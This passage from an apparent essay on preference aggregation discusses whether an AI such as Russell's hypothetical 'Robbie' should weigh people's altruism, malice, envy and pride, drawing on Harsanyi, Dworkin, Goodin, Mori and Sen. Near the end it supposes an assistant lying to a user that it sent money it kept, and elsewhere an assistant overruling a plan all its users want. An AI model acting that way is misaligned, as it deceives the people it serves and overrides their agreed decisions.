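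A critic can reject this starting point because the chooser in Harsanyi's thought experiment, who does not know which person they will be, might care about their future children and want that preference to count. The philosopher Eric Rakowski says that a utilitarianism without external preferences abandons its motivating idea. Chang answers that this is true only if Harsanyi's thought experiment is the motivating idea, and that the thought experiment needs a defence.

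Self-interest is also a problem for the impartial observer. Bob's preference for himself over strangers is as partial as his preference for Alice, yet Dworkin and Chang count only the first. Chang answers that self-regarding preferences benefit particular people only incidentally, as a taste for music benefits those born with musical talent. So Bob's preference counts if he buys tickets to Alice's concerts because he likes her voice, but not if he wants her to prosper because she is his sister. People's shares would still depend on whether others like what they have to offer.

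Part of Hart's objection no longer applies if people can give away what they receive. Suppose Bob's caring factor for Alice is 2, as a parent's might be, and Robbie ignores it and splits the 120 units equally. Bob can then give Alice 20 of his 60, which leaves him with 40 and her with 80, the division he likes best. If Robbie had counted Bob's affection, Bob would have received only 30. But this works only for things that people can hand over. The sick child's parents cannot pass on a dose that the orphan has already taken, and Bob cannot build a playground if he has no money.

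Chang would still count moral convictions that shape how people live their own lives, such as an ascetic's.

### Harsanyi's change of mind

In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi counted people's partiality towards their families and friends and left out only antisocial preferences such as malice and envy. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had accepted Dworkin's claim that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests leaving out all external preferences, including altruistic ones. With this change, the medicine goes to the orphan instead of the child with two loving parents.

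The change is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. Read literally, the principle implies that Alice's recovery is good for Bob if he wants it, so a sum of what is good for people should apparently include it. Harsanyi could reply that her recovery is not good for Bob, but that would restrict the principle to preferences about one's own life. Or he could reply that it is good for Bob but gives Alice no extra claim on things other people need. On the second reply, an assistant that serves only Bob could take his love for Alice fully into account, while a machine dividing medicine among several families would ignore it.

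### Goodin's case for laundering preferences

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, a 1995 book that reprints an essay from 1986, the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two points at which to block an objectionable preference. An output filter lets every preference into the calculation and then forbids certain results, as legal rights usually do. An input filter excludes some preferences from the calculation, which Goodin calls laundering.

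Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, but no one can tell from a vote which part of the voter's motive was personal, so he proposed rights against decisions that external preferences probably produced. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, objected that in a large democracy almost every law passes in response to external preferences. Dworkin had defended minimum-wage laws by arguing that they were unlikely to depend on such preferences. Regan replied that people unaffected by these laws support them because they think the result is fairer.

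Goodin prefers input filters because he thinks counting a degrading preference is disrespectful even if it doesn't change the outcome. Suppose Robbie counts the neighbours' contempt for Alice when it scores each plan, but a separate rule stops it from harming her. The rule protects her interests, but Robbie has still treated their contempt as a reason to harm her.

Goodin wants to justify laundering by people's own preferences, rather than by somebody else's view of what they should want. He argues, for instance, that a choice may misrepresent what the chooser prefers, and that people may have preferences they wish they did not have. Neither point applies to Bob's affection for Alice, which involves no mistake and which he does not want to lose. But Bob has a reason to want Robbie to ignore it. In the running example, his total utility, including the part that comes from his altruism, is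 6.14 if Robbie ignores his affection and splits the money equally, and 6.01 if Robbie counts it. Alice would object to Robbie ignoring it, because she would lose 12 units.

People may also agree to give up meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same, which Goodin calls reciprocal forbearance. Parents might likewise agree not to count their love for their children, if each feared competing with a larger family. But they could limit the agreement to cases where two loved children need the same medicine, and still count their love against an orphan, who has no parents to give anything up in return. Mutual advantage therefore gives the orphan little protection. Goodin admits that a majority will never need some minorities' forbearance, and that only moral principle can explain why it would tolerate rules protecting them.

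Goodin also argues that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. He cites a study of Thai village meetings about public works, where people often voted differently from how they had said they would, and concern for the community grew more important during the discussion. One vote almost never changes an election's result, so a selfish voter has little reason to turn up, while someone who votes on principle can get satisfaction from voting whatever the outcome.

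In public meetings and elections, people hold back their selfish preferences, which are the ones Dworkin wants to count. A machine that observed people only in these settings would therefore learn mostly what Dworkin calls external preferences, while one that observed their shopping would learn mostly personal ones.

### Letting each person decide about their own life

Mori starts from individual sovereignty rather than judging which preferences deserve weight. This is the condition that kept Alice's relatives from stopping her motorcycle rides, and it applies to lotteries, which assign a probability to each complete outcome for society. If two lotteries differ in Bob's chances but give everyone else the same joint probabilities, society must rank them as Bob does.

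Mori's first theorem also assumes that people's preferences satisfy a condition called mutual independence, which means they do not care how their own luck is correlated with other people's. Suppose a coin toss gives Bob and Alice either 100 each or nothing each. Another toss gives 100 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each has an even chance of 100 in both cases, so if Bob's preferences satisfy mutual independence, he is indifferent between the two. For people who maximise expected utility, the condition holds only if total utility splits into two parts:

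U_i = w_i(i's own outcome) + v_i(everyone else's outcomes)

Here w_i is what person i wants for their own life, and v_i is their feelings about other people. Russell's formula has this form even with envy and pride included. Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not, because someone who dislikes gaps between people prefers the toss in which both win or both lose. Mori's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a person who cares specifically about being ahead or behind.

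The theorem states that if everyone's preferences satisfy mutual independence and society maximises expected utility, society respects sovereignty if and only if its utility is

a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + aₙ·wₙ

where every weight is positive. The feelings about others, v_i, have disappeared. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two lotteries that give Bob the same chances and everyone else the same joint chances. By mutual independence, Bob is indifferent between them, so by sovereignty society is too. Society's utility must therefore also split into a part that depends on Bob's outcome and a part that depends on everyone else's.
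2. The same is true for each person. One can turn any outcome into any other by changing what happens to one person at a time, and each change affects society's utility by an amount that depends only on that person. Society's utility is therefore a sum of separate parts, one for each person.
3. Hold everyone else's outcome fixed and vary Bob's. Society must rank every gamble over Bob's outcome as he does. Two expected-utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so society's part for Bob is a positive multiple of w_B, plus a constant that makes no difference.

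Sovereignty concerns only decisions that affect one person, but the theorem extends the exclusion to decisions that affect everybody. That extension depends on being able to change one person's outcome at a time, which is often impossible. If Robbie has to hand out all 120 units, it cannot change what Bob gets without changing what Alice gets. No two options then differ for only one person, so sovereignty places no limit on what Robbie may do.

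Mori's own example has three people and three houses. If someone would rather have house A than house B, their ranking of the possible allocations doesn't show whether they like A better or want to keep a neighbour out of it. Adding one spare house is enough to make the theorem hold again, because people can then move one at a time. Letting Robbie leave some of the money undistributed would also be enough.

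### Weights from a geometric mean

The first theorem requires only that the weights be positive. Mori's second theorem supports the geometric mean described earlier. Besides requiring everyone to care at least slightly about everyone else, it assumes that each person accepts the others' views of their own lives. If α_ij is the weight person i gives to person j, society's weight on j is the geometric mean

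a_j = (α_1j × α_2j × … × α_nj)^(1/n)

Mori derives this formula from three conditions. If everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. It must not matter which person holds which preferences. And when a decision affects only some people, society must ignore how anyone feels about the people who are unaffected.

An ordinary average would not work because it can give inconsistent results. Suppose Alice gives herself and Bob four times as much weight as Carol, while Bob and Carol weight all three people equally. On average, Alice counts for 2 Carols, since (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, and Carol counts for 0.75 of a Bob, since (1/4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.75. These figures imply that Alice counts for 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 Bobs, although all three people agree that she and Bob count equally. With geometric means, the two figures are about 1.59 and 0.63, which multiply to 1, so Alice and Bob count equally.

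Now suppose there are only two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's caring factor for Bob is 0.25, so she gives herself four times as much weight as him. Bob's caring factor for Alice is 0.5, so he gives her half as much weight as himself. The ratios of Alice's weight to Bob's are therefore 4 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is √2. With logarithmic well-being and 120 units to divide, the three ways of setting the weights compare as follows.

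| Method | Alice's weight relative to Bob's | Bob / Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 60 / 60 |
| Russell's sum | 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 | 54.5 / 65.5 |
| Geometric mean | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 49.7 / 70.3 |

But the second theorem holds only for three or more people. With two, there is no third person like Carol through whom an inconsistency could show up, and Mori shows that other kinds of average also meet his conditions. An ordinary average of 4 and 0.5 would give Alice a relative weight of 2.25, and a harmonic mean would give her about 0.89. The conditions allow any figure between 0.5 and 4, so they don't single out the √2 that the formula gives for two people.

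The earlier example showed that the formula gives Alice more weight when she cares very little about Bob. The next table shows her weight relative to his if his caring factor stays at 0.5. The last column adds eight acquaintances who care equally about Alice and Bob.

| Alice's caring factor for Bob | Russell's sum, two people | Geometric mean, two people | Geometric mean, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
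| 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 7.1 | 1.48 |
| 0.0001 | 1.50 | 71 | 2.34 |
| 0 | 1.50 | no value | no value |

In Russell's sum, a selfish Alice only deprives Bob of the extra weight her affection would have given him, so her weight relative to his never goes above 1.5. With the geometric mean, her relative weight grows without limit as her caring factor approaches zero, and the formula breaks down at zero. Adding people slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In the group of ten, if Alice cut her stated caring factor from 0.1 to one ten-billionth, her weight relative to Bob's would rise about eightfold, which gives her a strong reason to exaggerate her selfishness. In a group of millions, one person's claim would have almost no effect.

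Mori acknowledges a more serious worry, that society inherits people's prejudices and that someone with many friends or a large family may get more weight. This is Dworkin's objection again. Suppose the two parents in the medicine example have a caring factor of 1 for their child, and everyone has a caring factor of 0.1 for people outside their own family. Among these four people, the child's weight is about 3.2 times the orphan's, so the child still gets the dose even though the orphan would gain twice as much from it.

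If 96 strangers who care equally about both children join the group, the ratio falls to about 1.05 and the orphan gets the dose. Adding more people therefore dilutes private favouritism, but not a prejudice that most people share. If 90 people out of 100 give members of a minority half the weight they give others, and the other ten weight everyone equally, society gives the minority about 0.54 of the normal weight. Mori suggests that this danger could justify courts and constitutions that respond less directly to people's preferences. In Goodin's terms, such courts and constitutions are output filters.

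Someone who shares Dworkin's concern could accept the first theorem and make the weights equal, but equal weights are meaningful only if people's utilities are on a common scale, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

### When everyone wants the same thing

The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that this principle, though it seems almost undeniable, can conflict with letting people decide about their own lives. In his example, which Chang discusses at length, a prude and a lewd man could each read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read it, but would mind even more if the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more. The following numbers fit Sen's story, though his argument doesn't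 depend on them.

| Outcome | Prude's total utility | Lewd man's total utility | Sum of total utilities | Sum without feelings about the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lewd man reads | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The prude reads | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Given a choice between reading and nobody reading, the lewd man would rather read and the prude would rather not. Each choice affects only that man's own reading. If each man decides for himself, the lewd man reading is better than nobody reading, which is better than the prude reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so the Pareto principle makes the ranking circular.

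Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot be a universal rule. Allan Gibbard proposed instead that people should be able to trade their rights. For example, the prude could agree to read the book on condition that the lewd man did not. Sen objected that Gibbard's proposal always sacrifices personal rights when they conflict with the Pareto principle, and that the lewd man might find it hard to make sure the prude really read the book.

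Chang defends Gibbard by arguing that nobody imposes anything on anyone. Each man's feelings about the other outweigh only his own preference about reading, and he ranks them that way himself. If either man refuses the deal on principle, then they do not both prefer it, all things considered, and the conflict disappears. Chang would therefore leave out external preferences when people disagree but respect them when everyone agrees. As a result, his social rankings violate some technical conditions that theorists often impose.

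Some models that include caring avoid this conflict. If every caring factor in Russell's model is positive, the sum of total utilities is also a weighted sum of well-being with positive weights, so it respects sovereignty and rises whenever everyone's utility rises. Conflicts like Sen's arise when people care about others' lives in ways those others reject.

The geometric mean can violate the Pareto principle even when nobody is meddlesome, as Mori points out. Suppose Bob weights himself, Alice and Carol equally. Alice and Carol each give Bob as much weight as themselves, but give each other only an eighth as much. The geometric means of the weights are then 1 for Bob and 1/2 for each woman. Suppose a plan lowers Bob's well-being by 11 and raises each woman's by 10. Bob's total utility rises by 9, because he cares about them, and Alice's and Carol's each rise by 0.25. All three want the plan,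 but society's score for it is −11 + 5 + 5 = −1, so society rejects it.

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and reach the opposite result. They prove that any social ranking that respects the principle must closely mirror people's ethical views. People's dislike of income inequality among strangers puts tight bounds on how much society may dislike inequality. If people are paternalistic about each other's choices, society must be paternalistic too. In Mori's summary of their model, each person's utility is the sum of a part about their own consumption and a part about the consumption of society as a whole. The parts about society then almost entirely determine any social ranking that rises with each person's utility.

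In a large population, many weak preferences about someone else's life can outweigh that person's own strong preference. If ten million strangers replaced Alice's ten relatives in the motorcycle example, and each was willing to give up one millionth of a unit to make her stop, their preferences would total 10 units against her 3. A machine that added up total utilities would therefore stop her. Chang's worry about utilitarians who become pollsters is justified in large societies, because the Pareto principle makes the social ranking follow public opinion.

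### A machine that serves many people

These theorems are about societies, so applying them to machines is an inference. A machine that added up total utilities for a whole country would need to know with extraordinary precision how people feel about strangers. As in the case of the singer, caring factors of one millionth can add 10 to a person's weight in a country of ten million, and no experiment measures feelings that weak. If people cared about every stranger as much as participants cared about their partners in Stanley and colleagues' game, Alice's own preferences would supply less than a millionth of the weight on her well-being.

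A machine that respected sovereignty could learn most of what it needed from decisions that affect only the person making them, such as what they eat or what risks they take with their own safety. If people's preferences satisfy mutual independence, affection and envy do not influence these decisions, so the machine would not have to tell an affectionate, envious person from one who is neither. It would still need weights, which these decisions do not provide.

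Giving up the Pareto principle matters more when the machine serves only a few people. Millions of people almost never agree about anything that affects them all, so a machine for a whole country would rarely have to reject a plan that everyone wanted. Three siblings often agree, so a household assistant would face this choice more often. If Bob, Alice and Carol all understood the plan that lowers Bob's well-being by 11 and still wanted it, an assistant that refused would be overruling everyone it serves. Chang's exception for unanimous agreement is therefore more valuable in a household, provided the assistant can tell that Bob's consent is real and that nobody pressured him into it.

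## Should malice, envy and pride be given any weight?

If a machine maximizes the sum of people's utilities, it gives an envious person more than someone identical except for the envy. Suppose Robbie has 100 units of money to divide between Alice and Bob, and well-being is again the logarithm of what each person has. Neither has a caring factor for the other, but Alice has an envy coefficient of 0.5. By Russell's formula, her utility is 1.5·w_A − 0.5·w_B, while Bob's is w_B. In the sum, her well-being has a weight of 1.5 and his 0.5, so Robbie gives her 75 units and him 25. Without her envy, they would get 50 each.

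Alice's share in this example is 50·(1 + E), so she gets 95 units if her envy coefficient, E, is 0.9. If E is 1, Bob's weight is zero and Alice gets all 100 units. If E is above 1, Robbie would make Bob's life worse even if Alice received nothing.

If envy hurt Alice only while she was behind, Robbie would stop at the equal split. But if she didn't mind being behind and had a pride coefficient of 0.5 whenever she was ahead, she would still get 75.

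### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

Two essays in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) give opposite answers on whether such preferences should count. Harsanyi's essay leaves "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the sum even when they are a person's true preferences.

Harsanyi argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. If goodwill is Robbie's reason for helping Alice, it cannot oblige Robbie to help her hurt Bob out of malice. Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of Alice's personality from the moral community, so Robbie would ignore her wish that Bob suffer but give full weight to her need for food or medicine.

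This argument depends on Alice's motive. In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes Harsanyi's sentence about helping one person hurt another but stops before the words "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice". Without those words, the sentence would rule out much more, such as helping Alice win a job, which hurts the other applicants. The full sentence does not count against that help, because Alice wants the job and not their disappointment.

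The same words make the argument weaker against envy and resentment, which Harsanyi excludes but doesn't mention in that sentence. Alice may envy Bob without bearing him ill will, and may be just as content to catch up with him as to see him fall back. Harsanyi recognised that he had no general test for which preferences to exclude. He treated his exclusion as a special case of the philosopher Leonard Nelson's idea that we need to respect only legitimate interests, but noted that Nelson had given no clear criterion for legitimacy.

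The exclusion also doesn't follow from Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which someone chooses a society without knowing who they will be in it. The chooser might turn out to be the envious Alice, and would then want Robbie to count her envy. To exclude envy, Harsanyi also needs the premise about goodwill.

### Hare's case for counting everything

The other essay is by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who would count a sadist's desire in proportion to its strength. He accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. But he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a strong desire. He gives three reasons why sadists will almost never get their way:

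- The victim's suffering is normally more intense than the sadist's pleasure.
- Other people can often cure sadists or offer them substitute pleasures.
- Letting sadists do what they want has enormous side effects.

Hare also separates two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people need simple principles that they find very hard to break. They should weigh every preference only when they have time and full information, and mainly to decide which principles to teach. Hare applies this distinction in a reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984). In the case he discusses, a man has a consuming desire for a woman who would only slightly prefer to refuse him. Her right to refuse protects the weaker preference, but Hare defends it because general acceptance of the right best serves everyone's interests, weighed equally. Robbie's designers could likewise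 count malice when choosing Robbie's rules, and one of those rules would probably be that Robbie should ignore malice.

Hare's confidence about the totals is the weak point in his argument. Chang replies that the Nazis' desires need not be unusually strong if there are enough Nazis, and quotes Harsanyi making the same point in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). Harsanyi wrote that killing the whole minority would maximise social utility if the majority were large enough.

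Hare could answer that a rule against persecution would still have the best results overall. But he chooses rules by the same totals, so a large enough majority could change the rule too. He also suggested that institutions should discourage harmful desires in the hope that people would lose them. Chang objects that genocide would be just as wrong if the majority's hatred could never change.

Chang adds that the problem can also arise in realistic cases. Racist preferences could tip a close decision about segregation, and xenophobic preferences could tip one about immigration.

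### Malice and revenge

Russell says that envy and pride give another person's welfare a negative weight, exactly as malice does, but malice can lead Robbie to make two people as miserable as possible, which envy and pride cannot. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a feud and each has a caring factor of −2 for the other. If a plan lowers both people's well-being by 1 unit, each loses 1 from their own well-being and gains 2 from the other's loss, so both want the plan. When Robbie adds their preferences together, each person's well-being has a weight of −1, so Robbie would lower both as far as it could.

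Envy and pride alone can't lead two people to agree on such a plan. An envious person gains from a shared loss only if the other person loses more, and they can't each lose less than the other. This is a reason to treat malice more strictly than envy. But Harsanyi's exclusion can override even what both people want, because a Robbie that ignored malice would refuse a plan they had agreed on.

Apparent malice may be a response to wrongdoing. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite from punishing someone who has broken a social norm. Experimenters study spite with games in which players can pay to destroy each other's money. If Bob gives up $1 to cut a colleague's bonus by $5, Robbie needs to know whether the colleague had cheated Bob. Deleting the preference would discard a sign that the colleague may have done something wrong.

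According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, few people generally want to do others serious harm, but the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere. It cites a review suggesting that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that would deter nobody. Russell accepts that revenge helps to keep a community in line, but thinks deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. On his view, Robbie would weigh the harm of punishing the colleague against the benefit to everyone else, and Bob's anger would not count in favour of a harsher penalty.

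Russell also says that a suitably designed machine could learn the preferences of "sadistic demons" without behaving like them. That is true of a machine that treats what it learns as information about someone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that a system trained instead to imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it might acquire a spiteful goal of its own. Developers could filter such examples out of the training data, but they would need a way to distinguish spite from punishment that serves a purpose.

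### Resentment as evidence

Harsanyi lists resentment alongside malice, but people often resent things that are unfair. Suppose Alice and Bob do the same job for the same hours, and their employer pays her 40 and him 60. If each unit of pay gives one unit of well-being, their total well-being is 100, and it would still be 100 if the employer paid them 50 each. Robbie therefore has no reason to recommend a change. If Robbie also subtracts half a unit for every unit by which Alice is behind, the current pay scores 90 and equal pay scores 100.

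Counting Alice's resentment favours the fair result here, but only by luck. If Bob earned 60 because he worked 50% longer than Alice, and she resented the gap just as much, the scores would be the same and Robbie would still recommend equal pay.

Robbie would also miss the injustice if Alice had stopped minding it. Sen and Williams point out that someone living under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom, or may have been socially conditioned not to want it. They add that a fair deal can matter to a person who has no specific desire for it. If Robbie treats resentment only as a quantity to add up, the victims who have adapted best to unfair treatment get the least help.

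Robbie would do better to use resentment as evidence. Suppose a fifth of pay gaps are unfair, and workers complain about 80% of the unfair ones and 30% of the fair ones. A complaint then raises the chance that a gap is unfair from 20% to 40%, which is a good reason for Robbie to compare hours and pay. If workers are so intimidated that they complain about only 30% of the unfair gaps, the same rate as for fair ones, the chance stays at 20% whether or not they complain.

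Once Robbie has found that a gap is unfair, the strength of Alice's resentment no longer matters, because a colleague who never complained would be owed the same correction. If Bob has earned his advantage, Robbie loses no information about injustice by ignoring her envy, though it may still be evidence of what she wants, perhaps longer hours for herself. But Robbie needs a standard of fairness to tell the two cases apart, and people's utilities don't provide one.

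### Pride and the pursuit of rank

Some pride doesn't depend on anybody else doing badly. Suppose Bob finishes a marathon after training for a year. He may be just as proud if Alice finishes beside him. His satisfaction is then part of his own well-being, w_B, and removing Russell's pride coefficient would not affect it. If Alice's success would spoil his satisfaction, at least some of it comes from being ahead of her.

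This distinction addresses part of Russell's worry that ignoring pride could damage self-respect, but it doesn't cover the self-esteem people draw from their group's standing. Football supporters want their team to beat other teams, and a machine that ignored this would misunderstand them. But if the machine added up their preferences, it would favour whichever club had more supporters, and might have a reason to influence the referee. Most supporters want their team to win a fair match, so the machine would serve them better by keeping the match fair than by giving weight to their wish to win.

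Competition over rank can also leave everyone worse off. Russell traces the economic study of such competition to the sociologist Thorstein Veblen, who in 1899 described the harm done by conspicuous consumption, spending meant to display status. Hirsch's positional goods, which people value partly because others lack them, have the same effect. Suppose two people compete for status. Higher status is worth 10 units of well-being, a tie is worth 5 to each person, and buying an impressive car lowers the buyer's well-being by 4 units and brings nothing except status. If both buy the car, they tie and each ends up with 1 unit, instead of the 5 each would have had if neither had bought it.

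| Who buys the car | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only Alice | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Alice gains a unit by buying, whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob, so they both buy and end up with 1 each instead of 5. A machine that served both of them would advise both not to buy. It would not have to ignore status to reach that answer, because status adds 10 to every row and only the cost of the cars affects the comparison.

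Counting pride matters more when Robbie has only one title to award, because it would give Robbie a reason to choose the vainer candidate, who would enjoy the title more, over the one who had earned it.

Giving envy and pride no weight would not end competition over rank, because rank often brings other things people want. Alice may want a better degree than Bob's only because an employer will hire whoever has the better one, in which case her preference is for the job. Education also has benefits that don't depend on rank, as Russell's definition of positional goods allows, and those should count in any case.

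### Ignoring the wish but counting the distress

So far, Alice's envy coefficient has combined her wish that Bob were not ahead with the misery she feels because he is. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng separates the two in *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* (1999). He would ignore altruism and malice that don't affect a person's own feelings, but count the happiness or unhappiness that people feel about others. Alice's wish for Bob to lose his job would have no weight if she never heard about it, but her sleepless nights would count like anyone else's.

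This can bring back much of what Harsanyi excluded. Suppose Alice's envy coefficient is 0.5, with 0.3 coming from misery and 0.2 from the bare wish. If Robbie drops only the wish, the weights in the opening example become 1.3 and 0.7, and Alice gets 65 units instead of 75. If her envy is all misery, she still gets 75.

Chang describes an example from Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable just to know that a minority is present. Because this discomfort is real, a machine that counted all distress would remove the minority if enough people felt it.

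Williams suggested leaving out pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees proposed ignoring some unhappiness that a person "could just decide not" to feel. Neither proposal helps much with Alice, because her envy need not rest on any theory and she probably can't just decide to stop feeling it. Mirrlees's test could also discount the unhappiness of an underpaid worker who might learn not to mind.

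Robbie could instead count all distress but restrict the ways of relieving it. Suppose envy makes Alice 2 units worse off. Taking something worth 1.5 from Bob would end her envy, for a net gain of 0.5. Counselling that costs 0.8 would halve it, for a net gain of 0.2. If Robbie simply added up gains and losses, Robbie would take from Bob. But if Robbie gives no credit for relief that comes from making Bob worse off, taking from Bob scores −1.5 and Robbie arranges the counselling.

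Under this rule, Alice's suffering is a reason to help her but not to harm Bob, which is close to what Harsanyi wanted. The rule works like one of Goodin's output filters, since the distress enters the calculation but cannot justify certain results. It also has a loophole, because Robbie could relieve Alice's distress without harming Bob by hiding Bob's salary from her. That may do no harm if the salary is fair, but if it is unfair, Robbie would be ending her distress by hiding evidence of the unfairness.

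### Keeping altruism and dropping malice

Harsanyi's original policy kept affection and dropped hostility. The alternative is to drop both. To compare the two policies, suppose Robbie has 100 units to divide among Alice, Bob and Carol. Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 for Alice, Carol has a caring factor of −0.5 for Bob, and all other caring factors are zero.

| What Robbie counts | Alice | Bob | Carol |
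|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and malice | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Altruism only | 42.9 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Neither | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The asymmetric policy protects Bob from Carol's malice, but Bob and Carol still get less than a third each because Bob is fond of Alice.

In a division of money, favouring everyone else can reduce a person's share as much as hatred does. Suppose that in a village of eleven, ten people each have a caring factor of 0.1 for the other nine and no feelings about Bob. Each of the ten has a weight of 1.9 and Bob has a weight of 1, so he gets 5% of the money instead of an equal share of about 9%. He would also get about 5% if the ten had no feelings about one another and each had a caring factor of about −0.047 for him. The asymmetric policy corrects only the second division.

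Altruism can only add to people's weights, so under the asymmetric policy Robbie never makes anyone's life worse unless somebody else's life improves. Malice, however, can push a person's weight below zero, and Robbie would then harm that person even if nobody else's life improved. A designer could prevent this by setting any negative weight to zero. That rule would still let Carol's malice count in full in the three-person example, because Bob's weight stays positive at 0.5.

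Appeals to fairness tend to support dropping both benevolent and malicious preferences. Chang cites the philosopher Jean Hampton, who argued that the parties to an ideal social contract should set aside both kinds, because love and hatred each skew the terms for or against particular people. Harsanyi's premise also tends to support this if goodwill has to be general, since Bob's special fondness for Alice is not goodwill towards everybody. The economist Peter Hammond, whom Chang also cites, would keep "good" preferences about others and drop antisocial ones. His version openly relies on a prior moral view, because he uses ethical criteria to decide which preferences are good.

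Ignoring a preference takes less moral theory to justify when the person would rather not have it. Goodin's argument for laundering such preferences often applies to envy, since many people who feel it wish they didn't, but seldom to love, since few parents wish they loved their children less. If Alice is ashamed of her envy, her own preferences justify Robbie in ignoring it. But a contented bigot doesn't want to lose his contempt, and if he is well informed and has thought carefully, his own preferences give Robbie no reason to ignore it. To exclude it, Robbie's designers need a moral premise such as Harsanyi's claim about goodwill.

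## Should an assistant serve a person's sacrifice or that person's own interests?

An assistant that serves only Bob doesn't add his utility to anyone else's, so it can't count Alice's well-being twice. Its designers still have to choose whether it should maximise his total utility, which includes his concern for Alice, or only his intrinsic well-being. They could also combine the two by having it maximise his total utility while keeping his intrinsic well-being above some minimum.

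In the running example, Bob has 90 units of money, Alice has 30, and his caring factor for her is 0.5. An assistant that maximises Bob's total utility gives Alice 10 of his units, the amount he would choose himself. An assistant that maximises his intrinsic well-being gives her nothing, because each unit given away leaves him with less. If a floor requires Bob to keep at least 75 units, the first assistant still gives 10, because that leaves him with 80. If the floor is 85, it gives 5.

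The gift of 10 lowers Bob's well-being by 0.118 and raises Alice's by 0.288. Half of her gain, 0.144, counts towards his total utility, which therefore rises by 0.026. So the gift is a small benefit to Bob when measured by total utility, but a larger loss when measured by well-being.

### Sympathy and commitment

Alice's hardship may make Bob unhappy, and if it upsets him enough, helping her can raise his own well-being. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment, and *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) examines the definitions. In sympathy, another person's condition affects one's own welfare, as when knowing about torture makes someone sick. In commitment, a person chooses an act they believe will leave them worse off than another available act. Sen calls behaviour based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person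 feels pleasure at others' pleasure and pain at their pain, and so may gain by helping them.

The table compares three versions of Bob. All of them would give Alice 10 units, and the same utility function describes all their choices. In the table, "own well-being" includes any distress Bob feels about Alice.

| Why Bob cares about Alice | Effect of the gift on his own well-being | Gift that is best for his own well-being |
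|---|---|---|
| Entirely from sympathy | +0.026 | 10 |
| Half from sympathy, half from commitment | −0.046 | 0 |
| Entirely from commitment | −0.118 | 0 |

Sen objected to giving a person a single preference ordering and expecting it to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and describe what they do. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Bob's utility function predicts his gift correctly in every row, but it represents his welfare only if he acts entirely from sympathy.

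Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment by asking whether the person would have made the same choice without expecting it to be best for their own welfare. Suppose a pill would end Bob's worry about Alice without helping her. If he gives her money only out of sympathy, he has reason to take the pill instead, but if he gives out of commitment, the pill doesn't affect his reason for giving.

An assistant can't recognise commitment only by looking for choices that hurt Bob. Peacock points out that, on Sen's wider definition, a committed choice can raise a person's welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged, because commitment depends on the reason for the choice. Bob may feel cheerful after every payment to Alice and still be willing to pay if it made him miserable. An assistant that mistook his commitment for sympathy might stop the payments in a year when they no longer cheered him up.

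*Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* separates several assumptions that a single utility function combines. If Alice's troubles upset Bob, his welfare isn't self-centred. If he would help her even when it left him worse off, his own welfare isn't his only goal. If he pays her because he promised their father, he may be restricting the pursuit of his goals rather than adding a new one. A caring factor can predict the promised payment only until circumstances change. If Alice had started with 40 units, a caring factor of 0.5 would imply a gift of 3.3, but if Bob had promised her 10, he would still owe her 10.

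An assistant that serves a sympathetic Bob's well-being might deceive him. It could keep all 90 units for him and falsely say that it had sent Alice 10, which would please him as much as the gift without reducing his share. According to Peacock, Sen wouldn't count this as sympathy, because sympathy connects one person's welfare with another's, not with a false belief about it. But an assistant that maximised only how Bob feels would still prefer the lie to the gift.

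### Preferences and what is good for a person

The philosopher Daniel Hausman mostly defends economists' use of preferences to explain and predict behaviour, but he criticises attempts to define welfare in terms of preferences, or preferences in terms of self-interest. On his account, a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. So Bob may prefer that a library in a town he has left stay open, while knowing that it makes no difference to his own life. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) argues that economists don't need such an explicit definition, but leaving preferences undefined doesn't make them a measure of welfare.

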